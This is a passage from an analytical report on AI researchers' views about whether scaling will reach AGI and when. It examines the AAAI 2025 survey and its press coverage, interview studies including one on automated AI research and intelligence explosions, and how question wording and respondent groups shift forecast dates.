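Later progress doesn't settle the matter either. By the time the paper was published in 2023, OpenAI had released GPT-4, and more training data had brought further gains. But Michael and colleagues note that the best models also used new techniques, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback guided by written principles. Whether such a model counts as a scaled-up version of what existed in 2022 depends on how broadly one reads the word "existing".

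## The AAAI survey of 2025 on whether scaling will reach AGI

For a report published in March 2025, AAAI asked its own community about a similar claim about scaling, this time concerning AGI. Of those who answered, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Much of the news coverage led with that figure. The figure is good evidence that many people in AAAI's community doubt scaling will lead to AGI, but AAAI published few of the details needed to judge whether the rest of the field agrees.

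### The panel and the survey

Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher and AAAI's president from 2022 to 2025, chose 24 experienced researchers to write a report on where AI research is heading. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly through monthly online calls, and met in person for one full day in January 2025. AAAI published the report as *Future of AI Research* (2025). Rossi announced it at AAAI's annual conference, according to *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) on the AI news site AIhub.

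The report has a chapter on each of 17 topics, including reasoning, agents, hardware and AGI. In each chapter, the panel members responsible describe the topic's history, current trends and open research problems. A final part called "Community Opinion" summarises the survey answers on the topic. The rest of the chapter is the panel's own view.

The panel opens its chapter on factual accuracy by stating that "most scientists are pessimistic" about a solution in the near future. In the survey results at the end of the chapter, around 60% of respondents disagreed that the problems would soon be solved. That figure covers only the AAAI members and others who answered those questions, and most scientists may or may not share the majority view.

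Including Rossi, the panel had 25 members, most of them at universities. Another 15 people each helped with one chapter. The outside contributors to the AGI chapter were Yoshua Bengio of Mila, a research institute in Montreal, Peter Norvig of Google and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research. None of the 40 people listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as an affiliation, so some of the labs that have bet most on scaling had no one on the panel. But its members held differing views, and included both Oren Etzioni and Stuart Russell, who had argued in 2016 over what the poll of AAAI Fellows showed.

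AAAI's office staff also sent out a survey to get the opinion of its whole community, and 475 people answered. About 20% were students. Of all respondents, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% worked in corporate research. North America accounted for 53%, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%.

AAAI does not say in its introduction when the survey ran, how staff sent it out or how many people received it, so readers can't work out a response rate. Nor can anyone outside AAAI check who didn't reply, a check GovAI made for its 2019 survey. People with strong opinions about the direction of AI may well have been more likely to reply.

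The missing dates also matter because methods were changing while the panel worked. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1. Someone who answered before o1 would have had different "current approaches" in mind from someone who answered after R1.

### What the 76% answered

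The AAAI report describes the scaling question without printing it in full. Two of the possible answers were "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and the report gives only their combined share of 76%, so readers can't tell whether most of these respondents were mildly doubtful or nearly certain that scaling would fail. If there was also a neutral answer, the other 24% includes undecided people, and fewer than one in four expected scaling to succeed.

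The question seems to have had no time limit, and AAAI did not define AGI, so respondents with a low bar for AGI had much less reason to doubt scaling than those with a high one.

"Unlikely" can also cover quite high probabilities. If everyone who chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely" meant a 20% chance, and everyone else meant 70%, the average would be 32%. Like the figures in Etzioni's poll, the 76% is a share of respondents, not a probability.

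The result looks similar to that of 2022, when 83% of language researchers rejected the scaling statement. But that statement was about language problems, not AGI, so readers can't tell from the two figures whether belief in scaling rose or fell.

### How many people answered the question

Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about, so 475 is an upper limit for any single question. AAAI reports that slightly over 55% chose the reasoning questions, and the published percentages indicate that this was 262 people. For example, 61.8% of them gave a particular answer about symbolic techniques, which matches 162 out of 262 but no whole number out of 475 (293 would be 61.7% and 294 would be 61.9%). A total of 262 also fits nearly all the other percentages in the chapter.

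The same method suggests that only 167 people, or 35% of respondents, answered most of the questions about AI agents. AAAI gives the results for those questions as percentages to two decimal places, and a total of 167 reproduces almost all of them exactly.

The number of people who answered the AGI question can't be worked out from the published percentages, because they are whole numbers and fit almost any total. The passage reporting that 76% doubted scaling would reach AGI refers only to "respondents". The table shows what that figure would mean if the question had as many respondents as the agents questions, as many as the reasoning questions, or all 475. The margin of error assumes a random sample, which the survey did not have. The last column shows the share of doubters among all 475 if the people who skipped the question had been evenly split.

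| People who answered | Doubted scaling | Margin of error | Doubters among all 475 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 | 127 | 6.5 points | 59% |
| 262 | 199 | 5.2 points | 64% |
| 475 | 361 | 3.8 points | 76% |

Doubters are a majority in every row, so the missing total probably doesn't change the main finding. But AAAI's figures don't fully support the wording "76% of 475 researchers", and "76% of those who answered" is safer.

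People who skipped a topic probably differed from those who answered. Among those who took the reasoning questions, 79% said the topic was relevant to their own research. If people who work on AGI were likewise more likely to answer the AGI questions, the 76% may understate doubt among other researchers, since attendees at the 2018 Human-Level AI conference expected advanced systems much sooner than other researchers did. But people who were tired of hearing about AGI may also have chosen to answer so they could express that view. AAAI hasn't published the breakdown that would show which effect was stronger.

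### Priorities for AGI

AAAI also asked whether designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits should come before pursuing AGI directly. Of those who answered, 77% said it should and 23% chose AGI. In *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, van der Weij takes this to mean that researchers lack a consensus on AGI as the main goal. This is a cautious reading, since a large majority preferred the other goal.

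The 77% figure doesn't show how many respondents oppose building AGI, because the two options are compatible. A researcher who wanted labs to aim for AGI and to refuse to build anything whose risks outweigh its benefits still had to pick one answer.

RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that only a minority of respondents wanted to halt AGI research until there are ways to control the resulting systems. Someone can reasonably think that AGI shouldn't be the main goal, that scaling won't reach it and that research on it should continue. If the same people answered the questions about scaling and priorities, at least 53% both doubted scaling and put the balance of risks and benefits first.

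### How much of AI would have to be symbolic

People who doubt scaling may disagree about what else AGI needs. AAAI asked respondents to its reasoning questions what minimum percentage of *symbolic* techniques a system would need to reach human-level reasoning. Symbolic AI works with explicit rules and logic. For example, a symbolic program could build a school timetable by ruling out every version in which two classes share a room. A non-symbolic system, such as a neural network, could instead learn what a good timetable looks like from thousands of old ones.

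The 61.8% who said at least 50% became one of the survey's best-known results. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, an article on a technology news site, presents it as a sign of "strong consensus". The full set of answers looks more divided:

- 38.2% said 25% or less
- 37.0% said about 50%
- 24.8% said 75% or more

(AAAI gives the first and last figures. The middle one is the difference between 61.8% and 24.8%.) Nobody's answer fell between 25% and 50%, so respondents probably chose from a scale with steps of 25 points. The most popular single answer may have been the midpoint, which people also tend to choose when they are unsure. More people answered below the midpoint than above it. A journalist could have reported from the same data that three in four researchers think a system needs to be no more than about half symbolic.

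The meaning of "half symbolic" is also unclear. If a language model writes a mathematical proof and a small program checks every step, the neural network does nearly all the computing, but only the checker guarantees that the proof is correct. One respondent might call this system 1% symbolic and another 50%.

Other answers suggest more clearly that respondents want new designs. Of those who took the reasoning questions, 76.9% rated integrating learning with reasoning 6 or 7 on a seven-point importance scale. Respondents also rated six ways to make AI systems more factually accurate. New neural-network architectures came first, with 73% calling them important or very important, and 70% said the same of external fact-checking tools. New architectures also came first for making systems more trustworthy, with 77%, while 61% wanted to use understandable models instead of neural networks.

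These answers fit the doubts about scaling, since a new architecture is not a scaled-up version of an old one. They also show that many respondents expected the missing idea to come from within neural networks, not only from a return to logic. But a different group answered each set of questions, so the figures don't show what the 76% wanted.

Christian Bessiere, Holger Hoos and Subbarao Kambhampati, who chaired the chapter on reasoning, put more weight on formal logic than the survey's respondents did. They emphasise that language models produce *plausible* reasoning, with no guarantee that it is correct. When AAAI asked respondents which properties a process must have to count as reasoning, 37.4% chose guaranteed correctness and 23.7% chose the use of a formal system and solver, while 77.5% chose the ability to incorporate knowledge and 72.5% chose the ability to provide explanations.

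The panel says researchers may need to do more to explain the importance and successes of formal reasoning. That may be true, but the panelists know those methods well, and anyone who read only the chapter's main text would overestimate how many respondents shared their view.

### The problems on the panel's list

The panel also describes what current systems lack, and gives this as its reason for thinking AGI is some way off. According to The Decoder, the gaps include long-term planning, continuous learning and a basic understanding of the real world. The blog post *Challenges on the Path to AGI* (frankhjung, 2026) uses the AAAI report to discuss memory, adaptability, causal reasoning, physical embodiment and factual accuracy. It adds examples from other sources, so its list is not necessarily the panel's.

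Long-term planning is difficult partly because small errors accumulate. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Scaling could help, since a larger model may make fewer errors per step. A system that corrects its own mistakes would also do better, and frankhjung considers self-correction essential if AI is to work with less supervision.

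Continuous learning seems to depend less on size. Developers usually train a language model once and then keep its internal settings fixed while people use it. A user's correction doesn't carry over to later conversations unless the software saves it and shows it to the model again, and making the model ten times larger doesn't change that. Researchers are working on designs that can keep learning, and frankhjung mentions Google's Titans, which is meant to update its memory during use. Saved notes may be good enough for many jobs, though, so a system may be able to retain corrections even if its model can't.

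Understanding the real world includes knowing what causes what. Suppose hospital records show that patients who receive a certain drug die more often than others. The drug may be harmful, or doctors may give it mainly to the sickest patients. A system that has learned only which facts tend to appear together can't distinguish these explanations without an experiment or a model of how doctors decide. frankhjung links this problem to embodiment, because a machine that can act on the world can run its own experiments. But robots need a lot of physical data, which is scarce, and skills learned in simulation often fail in the real world.

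The panel notes that, as of December 2024, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored below 50% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. frankhjung reports that in April 2026 the best models still scored below 60% without tools or extended thinking. That is slow progress, but these scores measure only what models can recall unaided, and some models can also look up answers. AAAI warns that this helps only if the sources are good, since a system that searches the whole web may repeat a joke as fact.

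Adaptability has improved much faster. In April 2026 frankhjung wrote that AI systems often struggle with unfamiliar problems, and he pointed to the ARC Prize, whose tests measure how efficiently a system can learn something new. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI score on its newest test was 0.5% at its release in March 2026, when people could solve all of it. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model had scored 62.7% under standard conditions by September. These scores don't show how much of the gain came from scaling rather than new techniques, so they don't prove the 76% wrong. But a list of weaknesses from early 2025 is no longer a reliable guide to what AI can't do.

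### From "AI approaches" to language models

The scaling question was about "current AI approaches", which include language models, planning programs, the solvers that check computer chips for errors, and systems that combine several of these. Many accounts of the survey described the question more narrowly.

The Decoder's headline is about large language models (LLMs), although the article refers to "existing AI systems". Digital Journal keeps most of the original wording but cites the result in support of a statement by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI. In *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute*, on the technology site TechSpot, zohaibahd writes that 76% of 475 researchers doubted that adding computing power and data to current AI *models* would lead to AGI. The panel also narrowed the category slightly,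 commenting that the result suggests doubts about "current machine learning paradigms".

If scaling up everything now in use won't produce AGI, then scaling up language models alone won't either. Taken literally, 76% is therefore the minimum share of respondents who doubted that scaling up language models alone would be enough. Some of the other 24% may have believed that a language model joined to an existing logic solver would reach AGI with enough computing power, and they would have sided with the doubters if AAAI had asked only about language models.

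But taken literally, the answer was that no combination of existing methods is likely to be enough, however large. The headline about language models leaves this out, and readers could easily conclude that researchers think another existing method would work better.

Respondents may not have taken the question literally. By 2024 "scaling" usually meant building larger language models, and some people probably answered with those in mind. Their doubts would then not apply to hybrid systems. AAAI can't tell from the published figures which reading respondents used, and the difference matters because so many people in the field want to combine learning with reasoning.

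Some accounts were also imprecise about who had answered the survey. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributes the finding to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers, which conflates the panel with the survey respondents. Digital Journal says a majority of academics in the field appear to back LeCun's view. But a third of the respondents gave a main affiliation outside academia, and nobody knows how well the rest represent academics in general.

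The headlines in Gizmodo and TechSpot also presented a forecast as a judgment of strategy. Someone can think scaling is unlikely to produce AGI without thinking it is the wrong path or a losing strategy. A company might reasonably spend billions on a 20% chance of AGI, especially if larger models are useful and profitable along the way. Larger models could also be necessary for AGI but not sufficient. RTInsights saw "cautious optimism" in the same survey, which fits the respondents' reluctance to halt research but largely leaves out their doubts about scaling.

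### The panel's later discussions

AAAI followed the report with a series of online panel discussions. *The Past, Present and Future of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a notice from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, advertised an hour-long webinar on AGI for 16 June 2025. The speakers were Hoos, Russell and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, with Rossi as moderator. In December, AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) posted a video on AGI with the same four people, probably a recording of that webinar. AIhub published no transcript or summary, so the discussion adds nothing to the written record of why panelists doubt or believe in scaling.

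Hoos and Kambhampati discussed reasoning again in another video, and the topics AIhub lists for it include guarantees of correctness and why AI models shouldn't imitate human reasoning. The idea that they shouldn't raises a problem for the question about symbolic techniques, which made human-level reasoning the target. In the reasoning chapter, the panel points out that formal methods already succeed in science, mathematics and engineering because they reason far beyond human level. A respondent who thinks a largely neural system could match human reasoning might still want much more logic in a system that verifies computer chip designs.

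## Interviews and roundtables: the reasons researchers give

Researchers who tick "unlikely" or enter "2050" in a survey don't have to say why. AAAI's survey therefore can't show whether the people who doubt scaling share a reason, and the surveys of dates can't show why two people in the same field give answers decades apart. Interviewers can ask researchers for their reasons. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research organisation, interviewed eight AI researchers to see where the reasoning diverged, because forecasts of when AI will automate AI research ranged from years to centuries.

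Conversation also preserves the conditions researchers attach to a forecast, which a poll option such as "within 10 years" leaves out. An article on the 2018 Prague conference, carried by the World Economic Forum (2018), describes most answers about dates as full of caveats and "maybes", with open questions such as who would pay for human-level AI. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts, also looked for ideas too vague or intuitive to fit a survey question.

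However, interviews produce unreliable statistics. In a study of 25 people, each person accounts for four percentage points, and people willing to give a stranger an hour may not be typical. Someone also has to judge from each transcript what the person thinks.

### Whether and when, in 97 conversations

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. According to the project's page, *Interviews*, Gates selected 92 at random from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and found the other five through recommendations. In a talk that June, Gates (2022) described the papers as accepted, which would exclude anyone whose paper the conferences had rejected.

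*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* explains that Gates cold-emailed people and paid those who took part. The emails didn't mention AI safety, so they shouldn't have attracted people who already worried about it, but few people replied. Most interviewees were young academics, and 38 were PhD students.

Gates first talked about ten years of progress in deep learning, then described systems with the cognitive abilities to replace people in all current jobs, including chief executive and scientist. Such systems might come from more investment, better algorithms and better hardware, or they might need a "paradigm shift". Gates then asked whether this would ever happen, regardless of the route, and if so, when.

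Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang tagged the transcripts by theme and Maheen Shermohammed then analysed them, according to *“AI Risk Discussions” website*, a post announcing the project's site. The table gives each interviewee one answer. Anyone who ever gave a very wide range counts under that heading, and anyone else who gave several dates counts under the earliest.

| When AGI would come | People |
|---|---|
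| Within 50 years | 19 |
| In 50 to 200 years | 24 |
| In more than 200 years | 9 |
| A very wide range | 20 |
| Never | 21 |
| No usable answer | 4 |

These researchers seem much more sceptical than those who answered AI Impacts' survey the same year, whose median year was 2060. Even if everyone with a wide range leaned towards an early date, only 39 of the 93 people who answered would have expected AGI within 50 years, or by 2072. The wording may explain some of the difference. Gates asked about replacing people in all current jobs, which resembles AI Impacts' question about occupations, and that question produced a date of 2116 in 2023. Gates also asked when AGI would happen, and some people may have given a year by which they felt nearly sure it would have.

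Twenty-one people said "never", an answer that the gamma curves of AI Impacts and GovAI can't represent. Their most common reason was that they couldn't see AGI happening on the basis of current progress, although Gates had invited them to set aside how it would be achieved. They were judging the methods of early 2022, months before ChatGPT, so later progress could have changed some of their minds.

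Another nine people gave a date for AGI and also said, in the same conversation, that it would never happen. Some apparently changed their minds as they talked. This may help explain why fixed-probabilities and fixed-years questions produce such different dates. If many researchers work out a forecast only when someone asks, the form of the question can easily influence their answer.

The interviews may have changed what people thought. When Gates's team followed up five or six months later, 51% of participants reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% had done something new at work as a result. Gates had presented arguments about the risks of advanced AI in each conversation, so participants may have changed their minds about risk rather than about when AGI will arrive. Still, a panel run this way would alter the opinions it was meant to track.

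Comparisons within the group are only suggestive, because some subgroups contained only a handful of people and the tagging was rough. Huang knew who had said what, and Gates corrected some tags without checking them all. Interviewees who expected AGI later were more often academics, although this didn't hold for those who said "never". People who expected AGI sooner seemed to have more heavily cited work, whereas GovAI had found no reliable link between citations and dates. No one who worked on natural language processing expected AGI within 50 years, which fits the doubts about scaling that language researchers expressed a few months later.

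### AI that does AI research

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked about a narrower event, the automation of AI research itself. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports on 25 interviews from August and September 2025. A system that can do AI research need not be AGI, but it might help to build AGI. If it could design a better successor, and that successor a better one still, progress might speed up enormously. Field and colleagues call this an intelligence explosion.

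The team invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Seven were scientists at leading AI companies, and four had worked at one. Nine were academics, including five PhD students, and the other five came from smaller companies or nonprofits. Field and colleagues found some of them by searching for papers that used terms such as "recursive self-improvement", some through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They deliberately looked for people who disagreed with one another. The sample therefore shows a range of opinion among people most of whom had thought about the subject, and its percentages don't apply to the field as a whole.

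Participants disagreed about timelines, but the paper gives no range of dates. The closest it comes is forecasts of milestones other than AGI. One company scientist assumed that the length of software tasks AI can handle, as measured by METR, would keep doubling about every four months, and thought that "maybe" five more doublings would bring it to 40 hours. That would take about 20 months, until around spring 2027. A PhD student expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of training models within one or two years.

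Field (2026) reports in a later article, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, that 12 of the 21 interviewees who gave a clear answer (57%) thought scaling would keep working until AI could match human AI researchers. By comparison, at most 24% of AAAI's respondents thought scaling up current approaches was likely to produce AGI.

The two figures are less comparable than they look. Building AI that matches AI researchers is probably easier than building AI that matches everyone, and 11 of the 25 interviewees were current or former employees of leading AI companies. The academic paper also describes the question differently, as whether there is a clear, continuous path to automated research or large obstacles remain. Someone who sees a clear path may still expect it to require many new techniques. The team used Anthropic's Claude to categorize the transcripts for the paper's charts,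 including the one on this question, so a few borderline cases could have been classified differently.

Field writes that the interviewees didn't disagree about whether recursive improvement is possible, but the paper reports in one place that all but one acknowledged the possibility and in another that two clearly dismissed it. Nearly all accepted it in principle, yet 16 of the 25 expressed some scepticism about explosive growth. They disagreed mostly about the speed of improvement and about whether each improvement would make the next one easier.

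### Why companies and universities disagree

Company scientists mostly saw a clear path to automated research. Academics were more divided, and several named major obstacles. Field lists three explanations that interviewees gave:

- People who believe in the technology leave universities to work at AI companies.
- Company staff have watched their own systems exceed expectations, and outsiders haven't.
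- Companies answer to investors and have reasons to exaggerate.

The first two, selection and knowledge, are the explanations that the Prague survey couldn't separate. Interviews don't separate them either, although the mixed views of the four former employees are a hint that knowledge isn't the whole explanation. If seeing progress from the inside were all that mattered, people who had left should still think much like those who stayed. But systems had improved since some of them left, and people who lose confidence in a company may be more likely to leave it, so four cases aren't enough to decide between the two explanations.

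The investor explanation is weaker for these interviews than for public statements, because the company scientists spoke anonymously. They may still have absorbed their employers' optimism. All of them said they regularly discussed recursive improvement at work, with encouragement from senior staff.

Academics described pressure in the other direction. One professor said that in universities, people who don't criticise an idea seem not to know enough about it. A PhD student said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion risked being seen as "a bit of a crackpot". This could make academics' survey answers more cautious, though most surveys are anonymous. Another PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all. If so, many survey respondents are considering the question for the first time.

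The division has exceptions. One of the professors saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company scientist expected gradual change and criticised the "all or nothing" view of self-improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has authors from universities, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and from companies, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

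Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use, and only four expected a public release. If companies keep their best models to themselves, surveys made up mostly of academics will increasingly measure the opinions of people who haven't used the best systems.

### Having ideas and checking them

Field says interviewees who doubted that self-improving AI is near most often argued that general intelligence may need a sudden breakthrough that gradual improvement won't deliver. Some interviewees said AI lacked memory, and others said it lacked creativity or "taste", a sense of which experiments are worth running. Fifteen of the 25, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI.

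Two interviewees thought the main difficulty was judging ideas. A language model can quickly produce many research ideas, but someone has to pick out the few good ones. Developers can train a model to write code by running the code and rewarding what works. There is no such test for a proposal to change the direction of a field, because nobody knows for years whether it was right, and even experienced scientists often guess wrong. One PhD student added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while a model tends to learn what is typical.

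This argument could explain two patterns in the surveys. LEAP's experts underestimated progress on programming problems, which computers can mark automatically, yet gave a median year of 2050 for AGI. They may have expected fast progress only on tasks with checkable answers, and underestimated it even there. Respondents at the 2018 conferences thought the last nine percentage points of human tasks would take as long as all the earlier ones. The last tasks AI learns to do may be those where good work is hardest to recognise. The surveys didn't ask about this, so the explanation is plausible but has no direct evidence.

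The need for a breakthrough also helps explain why individual dates for AGI vary so much. Researchers can extrapolate a trend, but they have no good way to predict when someone will have a new idea. Some of Gates's interviewees therefore gave an enormous range.

Computing power came up in 11 of Field's interviews and data in five. Some participants saw a shortage of computing power as an engineering problem that companies would solve, while others saw it as a physical limit on explosive growth.

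### The roundtables with AAAI Fellows

A task force of the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), a committee of the Computing Research Association in the United States, held roundtables with AAAI Fellows during and shortly after AAAI's conference in February and March 2025. It then held roundtables with other AI researchers during March. The discussions led to *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025), a paper on what might come after today's deep neural networks.

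Jensen and colleagues don't say how many people took part. They state that the ideas in the paper are their own and not those of the people they spoke to, so the ideas can't be attributed to AAAI Fellows. The discussions also weren't independent of AAAI's survey, because Francesca Rossi, who led AAAI's report, attended at least one.

Jensen and colleagues think current systems fall short on continual learning, interpretability (whether people can understand how a system reached its answer) and alignment with complex human values. They also say large models haven't mastered causal understanding, complex planning or long-term memory. Much of this matches the AAAI panel's list, and memory came up in Field's interviews too.

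They describe six possible directions for research, including robots that learn from physical experience and teams of specialised AI agents that check one another's work. They required each direction to be possible, "but not necessarily likely", so the list isn't a forecast. It also doesn't rule out neural networks, which they expect to keep improving.

One direction is neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logic. The paper helps clarify AAAI's puzzling question about what percentage of a system must be symbolic. At present, developers mostly connect the two parts loosely, for example by letting a language model call a logic program or by using known facts to remove the model's errors. The longer-term aim is a single system that learns and reasons with symbols throughout. This is much harder because a neural network spreads its knowledge across a vast number of numerical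 settings, and nobody has a general way to translate those into distinct symbols and back. A respondent who said "50% symbolic" could have meant either design, though only the single system clearly needs a new invention.

Jensen and colleagues call an eventual change of paradigm "virtually inevitable" but say its timing is far from certain, and see no clear sign of when current approaches will stop improving. They argue mainly from history, since symbolic programs and statistical methods also looked like the final answer until something replaced them. Seven of the nine people who wrote the paper work at universities, and the paper ends with a call for sustained government funding of academic research. The group has an interest in claiming that industry's methods won't be enough, just as companies have an interest in claiming the opposite.

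Jensen and colleagues argue against relying on scale, saying that each gain takes more resources than the last, good data is finite and energy use keeps rising. They also quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote in 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it. On such a curve, each equal step in ability multiplies the required spending by the same factor. If that factor is ten, a company that spent $100 million to reach one level must spend $1 billion to reach the next and $10 billion for the one after. Altman emphasises that the gains are predictable, while Jensen and colleagues emphasise that the returns diminish. Both descriptions fit the same curve, so the two sides could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether anyone will pay for enough steps.

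Some of the 76% in the AAAI survey may have doubted scaling for this reason, since the question apparently set no limit on cost. But this reason can't explain the doubts of the language researchers surveyed in 2022, because the statement they were given assumed all the computing power and data that could exist this century. The 83% who disagreed with it were rejecting the methods themselves.

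## Why the surveyed dates differ

The table lists researchers' median forecasts for human-level AI, which range from 2040 to 2076 and use different definitions of the term. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports AI Impacts' 2016 survey, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports the 2018 survey of conference attendees.

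The last column is the median year minus the year people answered. It is the fairer column to compare, because the first and last surveys are about fourteen years apart.

| Asked | Who answered | Event | Format | Median year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom: 170 people in AI | Most professions | Fixed probabilities | 2040 | 27–28 |
| 2016 | AI Impacts: 352 authors | Every task | Mixed | 2061 | 45 |
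| 2017 | Walsh: 200 AI authors | Most professions | Fixed probabilities | 2061 | 44 |
| 2017 | Walsh: 101 robotics experts | Most professions | Fixed probabilities | 2065 | 48 |
| 2018 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues: 164 attendees | 90% of paid tasks | Fixed probabilities | 2043 | 25 |
| 2018 | The same attendees | 99% of paid tasks | Fixed probabilities | 2068 | 50 |
| 2019 | GovAI: 289 authors | Over 90% of tasks | Mixed | 2060 | 41 |
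| 2019 | GovAI's panel: 49 authors | Every task | Mixed | 2076 | 57 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts: 738 authors | Every task | Mixed | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts: 2,778 authors | Every task | Mixed | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | AI Impacts: 1,580 authors | Every task | Mixed | 2042 | 18 |
| 2026 | LEAP's experts | 90% of tasks in each desk job, better than a top professional | Year, if it happens before 2100 | 2050 | 24 |

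The AI Impacts rows count all participants, but not all of them answered this question (1,714 people answered it in 2023). LEAP's 24 years assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that condition, the wait is roughly 31 years. Etzioni's 2016 poll and AAAI's 2025 survey are missing because neither gives a median year.

Two rows can differ in the event, the question format, the people surveyed and the date of asking. Most pairs differ in several of these, so the gap between two rows doesn't isolate a cause. Better comparisons come from single surveys in which a team changed only one thing. They suggest that the event, the format and the choice of people can each double or halve the predicted wait. The method of pooling answers matters less for these dates, since it moved the 2016 median by only three years.

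### The event

The 2018 attendees estimated dates for several events in one sitting and in the same question format. Their median estimate of the time until AI could do 99% of paid tasks was twice their estimate for 90%.

The survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues probably overstates how much a definition matters to someone who sees only one, because it put these questions on consecutive pages in ascending order. A person who had just written "25 years" for 90% could see that the next answer should be larger. Respondents to the GovAI and AI Impacts surveys each saw a single definition of human-level AI. The median dates from those surveys, conducted from 2016 to 2022, are all 2060 or 2061.

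Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 that earlier surveys had often used less demanding definitions, which they expected to produce earlier dates, other things being equal. Müller and Bostrom's survey did produce earlier dates, but Walsh used the same definition as Müller and Bostrom and got the same year as AI Impacts.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the dates researchers give. AI Impacts asked when machines could do every task and when they could do every occupation. These questions describe nearly the same event, yet the median years that Grace and colleagues report for them were decades apart in all three surveys.

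| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Each of these gaps is larger than the difference between any two median years in the first table.

The 2023 survey also provided a third, indirect way to estimate a date, by asking researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If someone has worked on speech recognition for ten years and thinks the area has covered a third of the distance in that time, the same pace would finish the job in another twenty. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years from the direct question about tasks and 93 from the one about occupations. Reaching human-level performance in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them, but it is still surprising that the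 projection is so close to the answer about all tasks and so far from the answer about all jobs.

The way a survey describes the event it asks about shifts the dates by anything from almost nothing, when separate groups see different definitions of human-level AI, to many decades, when the wording leads people to think about jobs instead of tasks.

### The question format

The question format has a much more consistent effect. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the pooled forecast was 17 years away when respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, and 34 years away when they were given years and asked for probabilities.

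GovAI's 2019 data give a similar ratio. In Zhang and colleagues' regression on the logarithm of each person's wait, the coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format is −0.570. Since e^−0.57 is about 0.57, people who had that format gave waits about 0.57 times as long as the others, or 43% shorter. The paper's main text says "57% shorter", apparently because the team read the coefficient as a percentage.

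The team asks anyone citing these regression results to note that none would remain statistically significant after a Holm correction, which guards against the false positives that arise when analysts test many traits at once. This is less worrying for the question format than for the other traits, because AI Impacts found the same format effect in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

A survey that mixes the two formats gives a wait between those the formats give separately. The combined 2023 wait of 24 years is the geometric mean of the two formats' waits, 17 and 34 years (the square root of 17 × 34). If other mixed surveys behave the same way, multiplying their waits by 0.7 to 0.75 gives roughly what fixed probabilities alone would have produced.

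This adjustment removes an apparent agreement between two surveys. Grace and colleagues compared their 2016 respondents with Walsh's experts, whose medians were 2061 and 2065. They called the two questions "almost identical", gave their own median as 2057 (the 45-year wait reported elsewhere in the paper implies 2061), and concluded that their result holds for experts outside machine learning. But Walsh used only fixed probabilities. When the 2016 survey is limited to fixed-probability answers, its 45-year wait falls to between 32 and 34 years. That is about a decade less than the 44 years given by Walsh's AI authors, even though the 2016 survey asked about a harder event.

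Walsh's figure is an interpolation, so the two groups may still have held similar views. The matching dates are weak evidence that they did, because the dates come from different events in different formats.

### The people

The 2018 Prague attendees forecast waits about half as long as those forecast by attendees of the two mainstream conferences. Where a researcher studied can make as large a difference. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found a pooled wait of 30 years among people whose first degree was from Asia and 74 years among those whose first degree was from North America. The figures for China and the United States alone were 28 and 76 years.

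The gap between the two regions was small for near events and large for distant ones. Their respondents differed by less than half a year on when machines would be able to drive trucks, by about ten years on surgery and by 64 years on the automation of every occupation. The Prague effect was also larger for questions beyond the easiest stage.

Every later survey that looked for the regional gap found it, though it seems to have narrowed. In GovAI's data, the coefficient for a first degree from Asia is −0.472, which means that respondents with such a degree expected a wait 38% shorter than those with a North American one. (The paper says 49%, and the caveat about multiple comparisons applies here too.) In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, people who had studied in Asia expected machines to manage every task 11 years earlier than everyone else did. The comparison groups differ, so the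 narrowing is only approximate.

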